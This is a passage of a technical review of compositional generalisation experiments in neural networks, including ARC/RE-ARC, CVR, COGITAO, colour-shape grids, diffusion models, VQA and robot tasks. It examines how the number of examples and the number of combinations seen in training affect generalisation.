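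If no sequence in the test set is equivalent to one in the training set, a network cannot solve the test by reusing a mapping it learned under a different label. Separating the sets this way may also remove evidence that would help a network learn to compose, because two equivalent sequences can show how their parts work.

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested this use of equivalences. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that lead from one state to another. In one kind of world, the actions "left" and "right" undo each other. The training data might include the fact that "left" leads from state 2 to state 1 but leave out the fact that "right" leads from state 1 to state 2. The missing fact follows from the rule that going left and then right is the same as doing nothing.

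Networks trained to predict the results of two actions, without the intermediate state in their input, got an average of 96% of the missing facts right across three kinds of rule. Networks that received the intermediate state got less than 1% right. In this setting, a network can therefore reason from an equivalence between sequences, and a benchmark without equivalences could not test for that ability.

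Matches between outputs matter even more in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025). Each input has three symbols. One random table combines the first two into a hidden intermediate symbol, and another combines that with the third to give the output. The training data never includes the hidden symbol. But if two opening pairs repeatedly produce the same output when followed by the same third symbol, a network can treat the pairs as interchangeable. Accuracy on new inputs rose with the number of such matches in the training data. It stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, for inputs that no such substitution could connect to a training example.

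Chang and colleagues study equivalences between parts of an input within one task, while Pruthi and colleagues study equivalences between whole tasks, but the same worry applies. A network that receives only final outputs has to infer the hidden steps from patterns among those outputs, and the strict split may remove some of those patterns.

For the letter maps, this objection fails. Suppose the test includes 1-2 (map 1, then map 2), and the training data includes 1-4, 3-4 and 3-2. To find what 1-2 does to a letter, look it up in the table for 1-4, look up the result backwards in the table for 3-4, and put that through the table for 3-2. The backward step undoes maps 4 and 3, and the last step applies 3 again and then 2. Writing f₁ for map 1 and applying the rightmost map first,

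(f₂f₃)(f₄f₃)⁻¹(f₄f₁) = f₂f₁.

The three tables determine the missing one, even for a learner that never works out the individual maps. The same method works for longer sequences if the opening and closing parts are each treated as a single map. When 80% of the sequences are in the training set, suitable tables are almost always available. The direct models therefore scored 0% on problems that could be solved from their training data.

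The result for string functions is harder to interpret. Filter, mode and union lose information, so they have no inverse. The 14 classes also seem to depend largely on how a sequence ends. Pruthi and colleagues describe two of them. In one, sequences usually end with union or concatenate, followed by shift. In the other, they end with union, followed by concatenate. Holding out a whole class may therefore hold out certain endings, which is a shift in module coverage as well as in equivalence. The control for variety described above applies to the experiments on coverage, so it does not address this.

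A step-by-step model trained on the same strict split would help show why the direct models score near zero. If it did well, the training data would contain enough examples of each function in the right places, and the low score would be due to the direct models themselves. If it did badly, poor coverage would be at least part of the cause. Pruthi and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their case rests mainly on the letter maps.

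### A failure of training, not of final answers alone

Even on the letter maps, a score of 0% does not show that no network can learn to compose from final answers. Pruthi and colleagues trained each network on sequences with a single number of maps, so the networks trained on six-map sequences never practised on shorter ones. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a related task that combines given and hidden rearrangements. They proved that if every training example has the full length, a broad class of learning methods needs an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the data also includes shorter examples, a transformer can learn the task with an amount that grows much more slowly. This result may help explain the failure on six maps, but it does little to explain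 the failure on two, because there are so few steps.

The network's design also matters. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 40,000 artificial facts and on questions that combine two facts, like "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The networks learned to give only the final answer. Five per cent of the facts were never used in two-fact questions during training, and the test questions combined those facts with one another.

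Ordinary transformers failed completely on the questions, even when Kohli and colleagues trained them for a very long time, but transformers that ran the same four layers two or more times learned to answer them. This fits Csordás and colleagues' results with shared weights, because a network that repeats its layers can look up a fact at either step.

The ability appeared only after thousands of passes through the training data, long after the networks had fitted the training questions. Pruthi and colleagues trained their transformers, which had separate weights in each layer, for 100 to 200 passes. Kohli and colleagues' results suggest that more training alone would not have helped those transformers, but that more training with repeated layers might have.

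## Experiments that vary the number of examples per task

In the letter-map example, the scores of a learner that composes and one that fits each task directly differed most when examples were scarce, and were almost the same once each task had plenty. To look for this pattern, researchers train the same kind of network on training sets of different sizes and plot its accuracy against the number of examples. The faster the curve rises, the more sample-efficient the network is.

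### A million examples for each ARC puzzle

ARC comes with only a few worked examples per puzzle. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) introduces RE-ARC, a set of short programs, one for each of the 400 training puzzles, that generate new examples at random. Each program varies whatever the puzzle's rule leaves open, such as grid size or the number of objects. Hodel also wrote a verifier for each puzzle, which computes the correct output for any valid input, and used it to filter out faulty examples.

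Hodel proposed using the data to train a separate model on each puzzle and measure how well each model handles new examples of its puzzle. Hodel called this within-task generalisation and considered it much less relevant to ARC than across-task generalisation, the ability to solve different but related puzzles.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, ran the within-task experiment with a million generated examples of each puzzle. They trained a new network for each puzzle on 998,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others, counting an output as correct only if every cell was right. A plain vision transformer (a transformer adapted to images) solved 18% of the test grids. Many of its wrong answers had the wrong size, because the network received each grid as one long sequence of cells and had to count to find where the rows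 ended.

Li and colleagues then padded all grids to a fixed size and marked the ends of rows and grids, which raised the score to 66%. Giving the network better information about each cell's position and the object it belongs to raised the score to 75%. The final network, ViTARC, solved at least 95% of the test grids on more than half of the puzzles.

All these networks had the same amount of data, so the rise from 18% to 75% shows how much the input format affects a network's ability to fit a mapping. It isn't evidence that the networks reuse parts across tasks, because each one trained on a single puzzle and was tested on grids from the same generator. A network might go through intermediate steps within a puzzle, such as finding the largest rectangle before copying it, but its score would be the same if it didn't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully solve ARC,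 because ARC requires generalising across tasks.

On a few puzzles, the network might score highly by memorising examples rather than learning the mapping. Hodel guarantees only 10,000 distinct examples per puzzle. If a generator had no more than that, a million draws would include each example about 100 times, and nearly every test grid would also be in the training set. Most of the generators can produce far more examples, so memorising examples can't explain the average score.

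Researchers can also use RE-ARC to test generalisation across tasks. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) uses 320 of the generators for training and holds out the other 80, so both the tasks and the grids in the test are new. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) describes a single network trained on all 400 puzzles, with 1,000 extra examples of each, before it adapts to unseen puzzles. Such examples greatly improve ARC scores, but *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) leaves them out to compare solvers using only ARC's own training data.

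### Fewer examples, or less training?

Li and colleagues also trained ViTARC on smaller training sets for ten randomly chosen puzzles. The last column of the table is calculated, as explained below.

| Examples per puzzle | Average solved | Best puzzle | Weight updates in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 125 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 1,250 |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 6,250 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 12,500 |
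| 500,000 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 62,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 73% | 100% | 125,000 |

The rows probably differ in more than the amount of data, so they may not show that ViTARC needs more than half a million examples of a puzzle before it can solve it at all. Li and colleagues trained their networks with one pass through the data, updating the weights after every eight examples. They mention no other schedule for the smaller sets. If they used the same one, a network with 1,000 examples had only 125 updates, which is too few to learn much.

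The sudden jump in the last row also fits this explanation. Doubling the data also doubled the number of updates, and networks sometimes improve abruptly late in training, as Kohli and colleagues' did on two-fact questions. Li and colleagues instead attribute the need for a million examples to the network's size (about 2.8 million weights), but they did not vary it in this experiment. To separate the effects of data and training time, they could have made 100 passes through 10,000 examples, which would give the same 125,000 updates as one pass through a million. Without such a control, the experiment doesn't show how many examples ViTARC needs.

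A later experiment suggests that similar networks can learn simpler tasks from far fewer. Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2025), in *COGITAO*, built a generator for ARC-like grids with 28 basic transformations, such as moving every object up one cell or rotating it. They trained several kinds of small network on one transformation at a time, including one they adapted from ViTARC. These are the average scores over ten transformations:

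| Examples | Plain transformer | Network adapted from ViTARC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

The adapted network was 50 points ahead with 1,000 examples, but only about one point ahead with 100,000. Anyone who tested only with the largest set would conclude that the two designs learned these transformations equally well.

The zeros in the top row are much less informative. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues take them as a sign that the networks probably cannot grasp simple spatial transformations from scarce data. However, they made ten passes through every set, whatever its size. Their main experiments used batches of 64 examples and began with 200 "warm-up" updates, during which the adjustments start very small and gradually grow. If the same settings applied here, the networks with 100 examples received only about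 20 updates, so their training ended about a tenth of the way through the warm-up.

### Accuracy from 20 to 10,000 examples

*A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2022) introduces Compositional Visual Relations (CVR), a benchmark whose tasks, unlike RE-ARC's puzzles, were designed around a common set of parts. Its 103 tasks are built from nine relations: shape, position, size, colour, rotation, flip, count, insideness and contact. Nine tasks test one relation each, and the other 94 are compositions. Every problem shows four images, and the network has to pick the odd one out, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

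One composition combines shape and size. Each image contains two pairs of objects, and the objects in a pair have the same shape. In three of the four images, objects with the same shape also have the same size, while in the fourth they have different sizes. All four images contain two shapes and two sizes, so neither property alone gives the answer. This is a looser kind of composition than the letter maps, because the network has to relate two properties rather than feed the output of one function into another.

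Zerroug and colleagues trained some networks on a single task and others jointly on all 103. Joint training needs a task identifier because random variation can make more than one image the odd one out. Suppose the task is to find the object that differs in size. Two images show a small green object, one shows a large green object and one shows a small blue object. The large object is the right answer, but without the identifier the network might reasonably choose the blue one.

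ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had the best overall score. The pretrained versions in the table first learned from a million unlabelled images from the benchmark.

| Examples per task | One task, from scratch | All tasks, from scratch | One task, pretrained | All tasks, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28.0% | 27.5% | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 50 | 31.1% | 28.2% | 47.3% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 32.5% | 29.9% | 52.9% | 55.3% |
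| 200 | 34.0% | 33.9% | 56.8% | 59.5% |
| 500 | 38.7% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 68.9% |
| 1,000 | 44.8% | 59.2% | 67.7% | 79.2% |
| 10,000 | – | 93.7% | – | 93.1% |

With 100 examples per task, the jointly trained network scores 25 points higher if it is pretrained than if it is trained from scratch. With 10,000 examples, this lead disappears, and the network trained from scratch scores above 80% on 93 of the 103 tasks, up from 34 with 1,000 examples and none with 20 or 50. A large training set for each task can therefore hide a big difference between learners. Here, the difference comes from what one network learned about images in pretraining, which is not the same as an ability to compose.

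Comparing joint with separate training comes closer to testing whether networks reuse what they learn. The tasks share nine relations, so a network that learns "same size" from one task should need fewer examples of another task that uses it. When ResNet-50 was trained from scratch, joint training gave it no advantage with up to 200 examples per task, but a lead of 13 to 14 points with 500 or more. So something carries over between tasks, though only once each task has plenty of examples. It may simply be better vision, since joint training also supplies about 100 times as many images. But joint training also helped the networks pretrained on a million images, which suggests that better vision is not the whole explanation. Joint training lowered a vision transformer's accuracy at every training set size.

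Zerroug and colleagues also reduce each curve to a single sample efficiency score. If aₙ is the accuracy with n examples per task, the score is

SES = Σₙ wₙaₙ / Σₙ wₙ, where wₙ = 1 / (1 + log n).

The score covers six training-set sizes, from 20 to 1,000 examples per task, and gives results at 20 examples about twice the weight of results at 1,000. A jointly trained ResNet-50 scores 36.0 from scratch and 57.0 with pretraining, while random guessing would score 25. The score favours networks that learn from few examples, but it depends on which sizes the researchers choose. It can also hide a change in which method does better as the number of examples grows, as happens with joint and separate training.

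### What people do with 20 examples

Zerroug and colleagues tested 21 people on 45 of the tasks, with 20 problems per task. The people got 78.7% right. On the same tasks, the pretrained and jointly trained ResNet-50 got 45.7% with 20 examples per task and needed 1,000 to reach 78.3%. By this measure, people were about 50 times as sample-efficient as the best network. The human average is approximate because each person did only six tasks and only about three people did each task.

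People have had a lifetime of practice at seeing, which the pretraining was meant to allow for. Zerroug and colleagues also tried networks pretrained on ordinary photographs or on pictures with captions. With 1,000 examples per task, the ResNet-50 versions reached 69.5% and 74.4% respectively on the full benchmark. Both did worse than the version pretrained on the benchmark's own images, so broader visual experience was not enough to match people.

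But people already know what "inside" and "same size" mean, and they have practice comparing objects. They may only have to work out which relations matter, whereas the networks also have to learn the relations. The 50-fold gap therefore does not show that a network that already knew these relations would fail to combine them.

Lee, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction*, tested a model on an older set of 23 visual tasks, many of which CVR incorporates. The model was given each image as a list of objects and the relations between them, taken directly from the program that drew the image. It learned from a handful of examples in a way that resembled human learning, and did better than a version that used features from a pretrained vision network. This supports the idea that people learn quickly because they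 already have the relations. But the model also has a built-in procedure for matching objects that play similar roles, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary network would make good use of the same information.

### Learning the parts first

Zerroug and colleagues tested whether networks learn tasks that combine several relations faster if they have already learned each relation separately. In this curriculum test, they trained some networks on the individual relations until accuracy stopped improving, and then on the combined tasks. They trained other networks on the combined tasks from scratch. For most kinds of network, learning the individual relations first improved accuracy for a given number of examples, and convolutional networks benefited most.

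We would expect this result from a learner that reuses parts, but there are other possible explanations. Practice on any CVR task teaches a network to recognise shapes and compare four images. A control group that first practised unrelated relations would show how much of the benefit comes from practising the parts that the harder task combines. Starting with easy tasks can also help when they are not parts of the harder ones. *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025) reports that an artificial agent learned eight determiners (words like "the" and "some") in 15% fewer training episodes if it started with the four easiest.

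A network can also pass a test on a part without learning anything reusable. Zerroug and colleagues suspect that some networks solve the counting task by adding up all the pixels in an image. This method would be of little use in a task that requires counting the objects in each of several groups.

Wang and colleagues proved that shorter examples help, and found the same in experiments. A transformer trained on a mixture of one-, two- and four-step tasks learned the four-step task, while one trained only on four-step tasks did not.

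Recent work with language models shows that knowing the parts of a task is not enough to compose them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes three models that had learned two sets of primitives but had never trained on compositions that mixed the two sets. The models carried out individual primitives almost perfectly but failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 held-out compositions.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, after training that included some compositions. The test used 500 held-out programs that apply one operation to the output of another. Given 64 attempts at each, the model solved 25.1% of the programs whose outer operation it had practised alone, and 13.2% of those whose outer operation it had seen only inside longer programs. Practising the operation alone may well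 have helped, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Operations that need several inputs could not appear alone in training, so they fall in the second group, which may be harder as a result.

### Learning the compositions first

Zerroug and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training networks on compositions and then testing them on the individual relations with no further training. According to the first version of their paper, they used only compositions on which a network scored above 80%. Every kind of network did worse on the individual relations than on the compositions, although a network that solves a composition by combining separate judgements of shape and size might be expected to judge size alone.

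Zerroug and colleagues conclude that the networks do not necessarily break tasks down into their parts. This may be too strong, because even a network that composes perfectly could fail the reverse test. Suppose a network has correctly learned to pick the image in which objects of the same shape differ in size. In the task for size alone, each image contains only one object, so none of the four images fits that description. The network cannot detect that the task has changed, so it can only guess.

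Task identifiers do not solve this problem. A jointly trained network needs a label for "size alone", but if that label never occurred in training, its vector carries no information. Reusing the label for "shape and size" would specify the wrong task. Zerroug and colleagues also provide a version of the test for networks trained on a single task, which avoids the label problem but still does not indicate to the network that the rule is different.

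A fairer version would give the network a few examples of the individual relation and measure how quickly it learns. Networks trained on compositions containing that relation should need fewer examples than networks trained on other compositions.

### Many examples per task, and one combination missing

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues avoided the problem with labels by naming the parts. Their networks received an input grid and an ordered list of transformations, such as "crop the bottom, then rotate", and had to produce the final grid. Each experiment used three transformations, and the researchers trained the networks on all the possible two-step sequences except one. When the held-out sequence was moving an object up and then rotating it, they also held out the reverse order, because it gives the same result. This removes the kind of equivalence that Pruthi and colleagues warn about.

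The training set had 100,000 examples and only about ten sequences, so each sequence had roughly 10,000 examples if they were shared evenly. The network adapted from ViTARC solved 68.5% of new grids for the sequences in its training set and 0.0% for the held-out sequence. A transformer that reuses the same layers several times solved 79.0% for the training sequences and 0.1% for the held-out one. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also tried adding the three individual transformations to the training set, using up to a million examples, and training for up to 100 passes. None of these changes improved the scores on held-out sequences.

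These results are much stronger evidence than the CVR tests that a network can do well on its training tasks without being able to recombine their parts. The errors also support this conclusion, because the networks often produced exactly the grid that one of the training sequences would have given, as if they had ignored the new instruction and used a mapping they already had.

The experiment is severely restricted by having only three transformations. A network sees each one next to only a couple of others, and may have little reason to learn them as separate parts. More examples of the same ten sequences would not change that, but training on more sequences might. Kohli and colleagues' transformers, which also reused their layers, learned to combine facts after training on a far greater variety of combinations.

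### Trading examples of the whole for examples of the parts

In all these experiments, a larger training set also means other changes, such as more updates or more images. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) kept the total number of examples fixed and changed only the mix. Their networks learned from examples in the input, with no change to their weights. Each input contained 24 worked examples, and the network had to predict each answer from the preceding examples.

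The whole task was to compute b^(a^x) and give the remainder after dividing by 59. The numbers a and b stayed the same throughout an input but were not given to the network. If a is 2, b is 6 and x is 3, the inner step gives 2³ = 8, the outer step gives 6⁸ = 1,679,616, and the remainder is 4. The parts were the single powers a^x and b^x, also as remainders. The networks trained on 80% of the 784 possible pairs of a and b and were tested on the rest.

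Some networks received examples of both parts followed by examples of the whole task. Others received 24 examples of the whole task, with examples of the parts only in separate inputs. Both groups reached high accuracy on held-out pairs, though the first group made fewer errors. Here, even a test with held-out combinations does not show whether a network composes the parts or solves the whole task directly, because the input can contain enough examples of the whole task to solve it that way.

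Lee, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether networks compose or learn from examples of the whole task. They showed the networks examples of the parts for one pair of numbers, followed by examples of the whole task for a different pair. A network that composes should fail because it combines the wrong parts, while one that learns from examples of the whole task should recover as it sees more of them.

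The result depended on the mix of examples in training. Networks trained with ten examples of each part and four of the whole task failed, and more examples of the whole task did not help them. The same was true with eight of each. Networks trained with four examples of each part and 16 of the whole task began to improve after a single example, though only slightly. They seem to have composed when they had no example of the whole task and relied partly on direct examples after that.

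The mix also changed the order of learning. With 16 examples of the whole task, the networks learned to solve it from those examples before they had learned the parts. With four, their accuracy on the whole task rose sharply only after they had learned the parts.

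## Experiments that vary how many combinations are seen

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues used three transformations, which allowed only about ten training sequences. To test whether more variety helps where more examples did not, researchers need a larger set of combinations, and they must vary the number used in training while keeping the amount of data fixed.

### A grid of colours and shapes

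In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied how many combinations an image-recognition network sees in training. The network has to name the values of two attributes in each image, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has n possible values, which gives n² combinations. Every value occurs in exactly k of the training combinations, so the network trains on n × k combinations and is tested on the remaining n × (n − k). With ten digits, ten colours and k = 4, for example, it trains on 40 combinations and is tested on the other 60. Other details, such as position or background, vary freely.

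In the smallest useful grid, with n = 3 and k = 2, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored nearly 100% on new images of familiar combinations. On unseen combinations of digits and colours, its accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 percentage points. In every dataset, accuracy fell less for one of the two attributes, by between 3 and 17 points.

Uselis and colleagues then quadrupled the number of images while keeping the combinations the same, but accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. However, they ran this test with n = 3 and k = 1, where more images could hardly have helped. Suppose red occurs only with squares, blue only with circles and green only with triangles. A network that detects only colour can then name both colour and shape correctly in every training image, and adding more images of the same combinations would not change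 that. A repeat on photographs of real objects is more convincing because it used k = 2, so colour no longer determined shape. More images did not help there either.

More combinations did help. These are the results on unseen combinations of digits and colours, with 60,000 training images in both rows:

| Combinations in training | Images per combination | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
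| 40 of 100 | 1,500 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 80 of 100 | 750 | 95.1% | 94.5% |

One likely reason is that a larger k makes colour a worse clue to shape. If each colour occurs equally often with k of the n shapes, knowing the colour gives log₂(n/k) bits of information about the shape. This is 1.58 bits for n = 3 and k = 1, but only 0.32 bits for n = 10 and k = 8, so a network gains less from guessing one attribute from the other.

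This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose when Uselis and colleagues increased n and kept k fixed. Colour then provides more information about shape, yet the networks relied on it less. A larger n also means more training combinations in total and more values for the network to tell apart.

All these scores are somewhat inflated, because Uselis and colleagues reported each network's results from the point in training at which it did best on the held-out combinations themselves. They did this to give the networks the best chance of showing composition, which makes the failures stronger evidence and the successes weaker evidence.

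### Three ranges of coverage

Uselis and colleagues also examined the vectors the networks computed for each image. They describe three phases of feature learning, which are ranges of combination coverage (k/n) rather than stages in a network's training.

- **Below about 10%,** the vectors do not even identify the attributes reliably. A simple classifier trained afterwards on images of every combination gets less than 80% right, and the network itself is at chance on unseen combinations.
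- **Between about 25% and 75%,** such a classifier can read off both attributes almost perfectly, but the network gets only 60 to 80% right on unseen combinations. The information is there, but the rule that the network learned for reading it does not carry over.
- **Above about 75%,** the network gets more than 90% right on most of the datasets, and its vectors come close to a linear factorisation. The vector for a red square is roughly a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square", and such sums account for more than 80% of the variation between images.

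The boundaries are approximate, and high coverage was not always enough. On a dataset of 14 abstract shapes in 14 colours, a ResNet-50 trained on 13 of the 14 colours for each shape scored 80.1%. A vision transformer scored 66.0%, and one trained on twice as many images scored 57.3%. Linear factorisation and accuracy both rise with coverage, so the link between them does not establish which causes the other. However, Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough to generalise under an exact linear factorisation.

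Large pretrained networks might already have learned such a structure. To check, Uselis and colleagues took several of them, including DINO, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned from images with captions. They left the networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on their output vectors, using only some of the combinations. These are the results for unseen combinations of the abstract shapes and colours:

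| Pretrained network | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (vision transformer) | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 (labelled photographs) | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |

Across the datasets, the pretrained networks consistently did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they also improved as the classifier saw more combinations. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINO on shape. The pretrained networks are less likely than usual to have already seen the held-out combinations, because Uselis and colleagues generated the shapes themselves as random outlines.

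The size of a pretraining set does not reliably indicate its variety. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple", were rare or missing.

### Drawing a combination instead of recognising it

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in networks that produce images. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers trained small diffusion models from scratch to draw simple objects on request, such as a green triangle, and used fixed rules to check the colour, shape and other properties of the drawings.

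The main test used eight colours and four shapes, which gives 32 combinations. The models trained on 8, 16 or 24 of these, with a total of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, so the number of images per combination ranged from 208 to 1,875. Accuracy on held-out combinations rose consistently with the number of training combinations, even though each then had fewer images. Adding images without adding combinations brought no consistent gain. With 24 combinations and 10,000 images, the models drew every held-out combination correctly.

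The lowest setting has the same weakness as k = 1 in the grid experiments. Eight combinations that include all eight colours must pair each colour with exactly one shape, so a model can learn to choose the shape from the colour. Part of the improvement at 16 combinations may come from breaking this link, but accuracy improved further at 24.

Sethi and colleagues then varied the number of colours and shapes, using about 15,000 images each time. Accuracy on held-out combinations was near 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Training on the same share of the combinations can therefore give quite different results, because half of them means four colours per shape when there are eight colours, but eight per shape when there are sixteen.

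They also tested other pairs of attributes. For position and size, accuracy on size in unseen combinations rose from 46.3% at 25% coverage to 99.7% at 75%, while accuracy on familiar combinations stayed above 99%. Higher coverage also brought more images and longer training, so these comparisons isolate the effect of coverage less well. For shape and count, accuracy was low even at 75% coverage, with only 10.0% of shapes and 46.4% of counts right. Most of those drawings contained touching objects, which the scoring program merged into one.

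Training on many of the combinations did not help the models with values outside the training range. Models trained on 75% of the combinations drew new pairings of familiar sizes and positions almost perfectly, but got only 21.8% of sizes right when the requested size was larger than any in training.

### Questions about a missing pair

*Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) studies visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about a picture. The pictures show simple blocks, each with a size, colour, material and shape. For each of 29 pairs of values, such as "rubber" and "cylinder", the researchers removed every picture and question that contained the pair and trained networks on 25,000 to 560,000 of the remaining examples. They define the systematicity gap as the difference in accuracy between questions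 about familiar combinations and questions about the missing pair.

The networks generally became more accurate with more data, but the gap did not close. For LXMERT, a transformer that processes pictures and text, the gap levelled off at 5 to 6 points on average.

The gap varied widely around this average, depending on the pair of attributes. Material and shape have only six combinations, such as "rubber cylinder", because there are two materials and three shapes. For pairs with so few combinations, the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. For pairs with 16 or more, it was typically close to zero, even though each combination had fewer training examples.

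Colour, rather than the number of combinations, may explain why the gap closed. Every pair of attributes with 16 or more combinations includes colour, which has eight values, and no pair with fewer combinations does. Colour may be easier to recognise in an unfamiliar object than other attributes are. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that, even without colour, the gap was wider with four possible combinations than with six.

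The conclusion rests on that narrow range, and other results suggest that colour is a special case. Uselis and colleagues' networks had trouble with shape in photographs, while the pretrained ones recognised colour almost perfectly. The visual question answering study is therefore good evidence that more data alone can leave a gap, but weaker evidence about the reason. The grid experiments are more informative about the reason because they vary how many combinations are seen while keeping the same two attributes.

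### Sixteen robot tasks out of 64

In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which combinations a training set should contain. A simulated robot arm had to put one of four objects into one of four containers, then press one of four buttons, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks. The network learned to control the arm from a planning program's demonstrations.

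Each task contains three pairs: object and container, object and button, and container and button. There are 16 possible pairs of each type, or 48 in total, so 16 well-chosen tasks can include every pair exactly once. One way to choose them is to number the options of each kind from 0 to 3 and use only tasks in which the button's number is the remainder when the sum of the object's and container's numbers is divided by 4. Any two numbers then determine the third, so each pair appears in only one task.

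The network succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the 48 unseen tasks after training on 16 tasks that covered every pair once. A network trained on all 64 tasks did about as well, succeeding in 78.6% of attempts overall.

Networks trained on fewer tasks did much worse on unseen tasks, even when their training set included every object, container and button. In one comparison, success on unseen tasks was 0.8% with 4 training tasks, 24% with 8 and 82% with 16, although the networks had almost the same error on their training tasks. For a given number of training tasks, the networks generally did better on unseen tasks that shared more pairs with the training set.

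When Wang, Wu and colleagues fixed the total number of demonstrations at a small value, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than training on all 64, because each task had four times as many demonstrations. The difference shrank as the total grew. A network evidently needs enough examples of each task as well as enough different tasks.

Failure on unseen tasks also does not mean that a network lacks the necessary skills. A network that had trained on only four tasks, with no object, container or button in more than one of them, succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at the others. After further training with a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, it succeeded in 54.7%. A network trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did far worse. The first network had apparently learned to grasp, place and press, but not which part of the instruction controlled which movement.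 (The 54.7% does not measure composition, since by then the network had seen every task once.)

Which combinations matter depends on the task. In another experiment, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named a container only for the second object, so the first placement depended on a later part of the instruction. Wang, Wu and colleagues always used 12 training tasks but varied how many of the 12 pairs of first object and second container these tasks included. With more pairs, the robot succeeded more often on unseen tasks and less often tried to put both objects in the same container. Success on the training tasks fell, however, so an in-distribution test would have favoured training sets with fewer pairs, which generalised worse.

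### What "scaling" means when it works

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, but they scaled the number of different training tasks and the size of the network, not the number of examples per task. They generated new examples throughout training, so no task ran short of data.

Their main tasks are mathematical functions built from M modules, each of which is a grid of numbers Θ. A task picks up to K modules, gives each a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and adds them together:

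f(x) = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + …) x).

Here x is a list of 16 numbers, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is another grid of numbers that all tasks share. A standard fully connected network receives x and a description of the task, and has to predict f(x). In a second set of tasks, each of which combines several preferences, the network has to choose the best moves in a small grid world.

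With 16 modules and three per task, the network's predictions accounted for 95 to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out tasks. This was true for six ways of describing the task, including one that gave only worked examples. Performance improved with more training tasks, and the number needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better, given enough training tasks, even though they have more room to memorise.

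Redhardt and colleagues found that these results depend on which tasks are in the training set. Every module has to occur in training, and the modules must not split into groups that are never combined with each other. Generalisation got worse when they broke either condition. It also dropped noticeably when a few modules occurred very rarely, but not when a few modules were especially common.

These results largely agree with the others. A training set with k = 1 violates the second condition because each colour and its shape form a separate group, so Redhardt and colleagues would also expect networks trained on it to fail. But the condition is not sufficient, since the networks still failed on a grid with n = 3 and k = 2, which satisfies it.

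A more serious tension concerns how much coverage a network needs. Uselis and colleagues found high accuracy only above about 75% coverage, while Redhardt and colleagues held out as many as 99.9% of the possible tasks. But a tiny share of a huge set can contain a lot of variety. For example, if there are 32 modules and each task uses six, there are 906,192 possible sets of modules. A random 0.1% of them is about 906 tasks. On average, each module occurs in about 170 tasks, and each pair of modules in about 27. By the standard of the robot study, such a training set covers every pair many times over.

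Another robot experiment suggests that the share of combinations seen is the wrong measure. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and practised a third of the possible commands at each vocabulary size. Success on the unpractised commands was 85.1% when the vocabulary allowed 180 commands, but 29% when it allowed 48. Success on the practised commands was high in both cases.

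The effect of network size is less settled. Redhardt and colleagues' results hold for networks trained from scratch on well-covered tasks. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an earlier study in which larger pretrained language models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse, when fine-tuned to translate new kinds of sentences into formal meanings. A larger network may make better use of varied training data but still need that variety.

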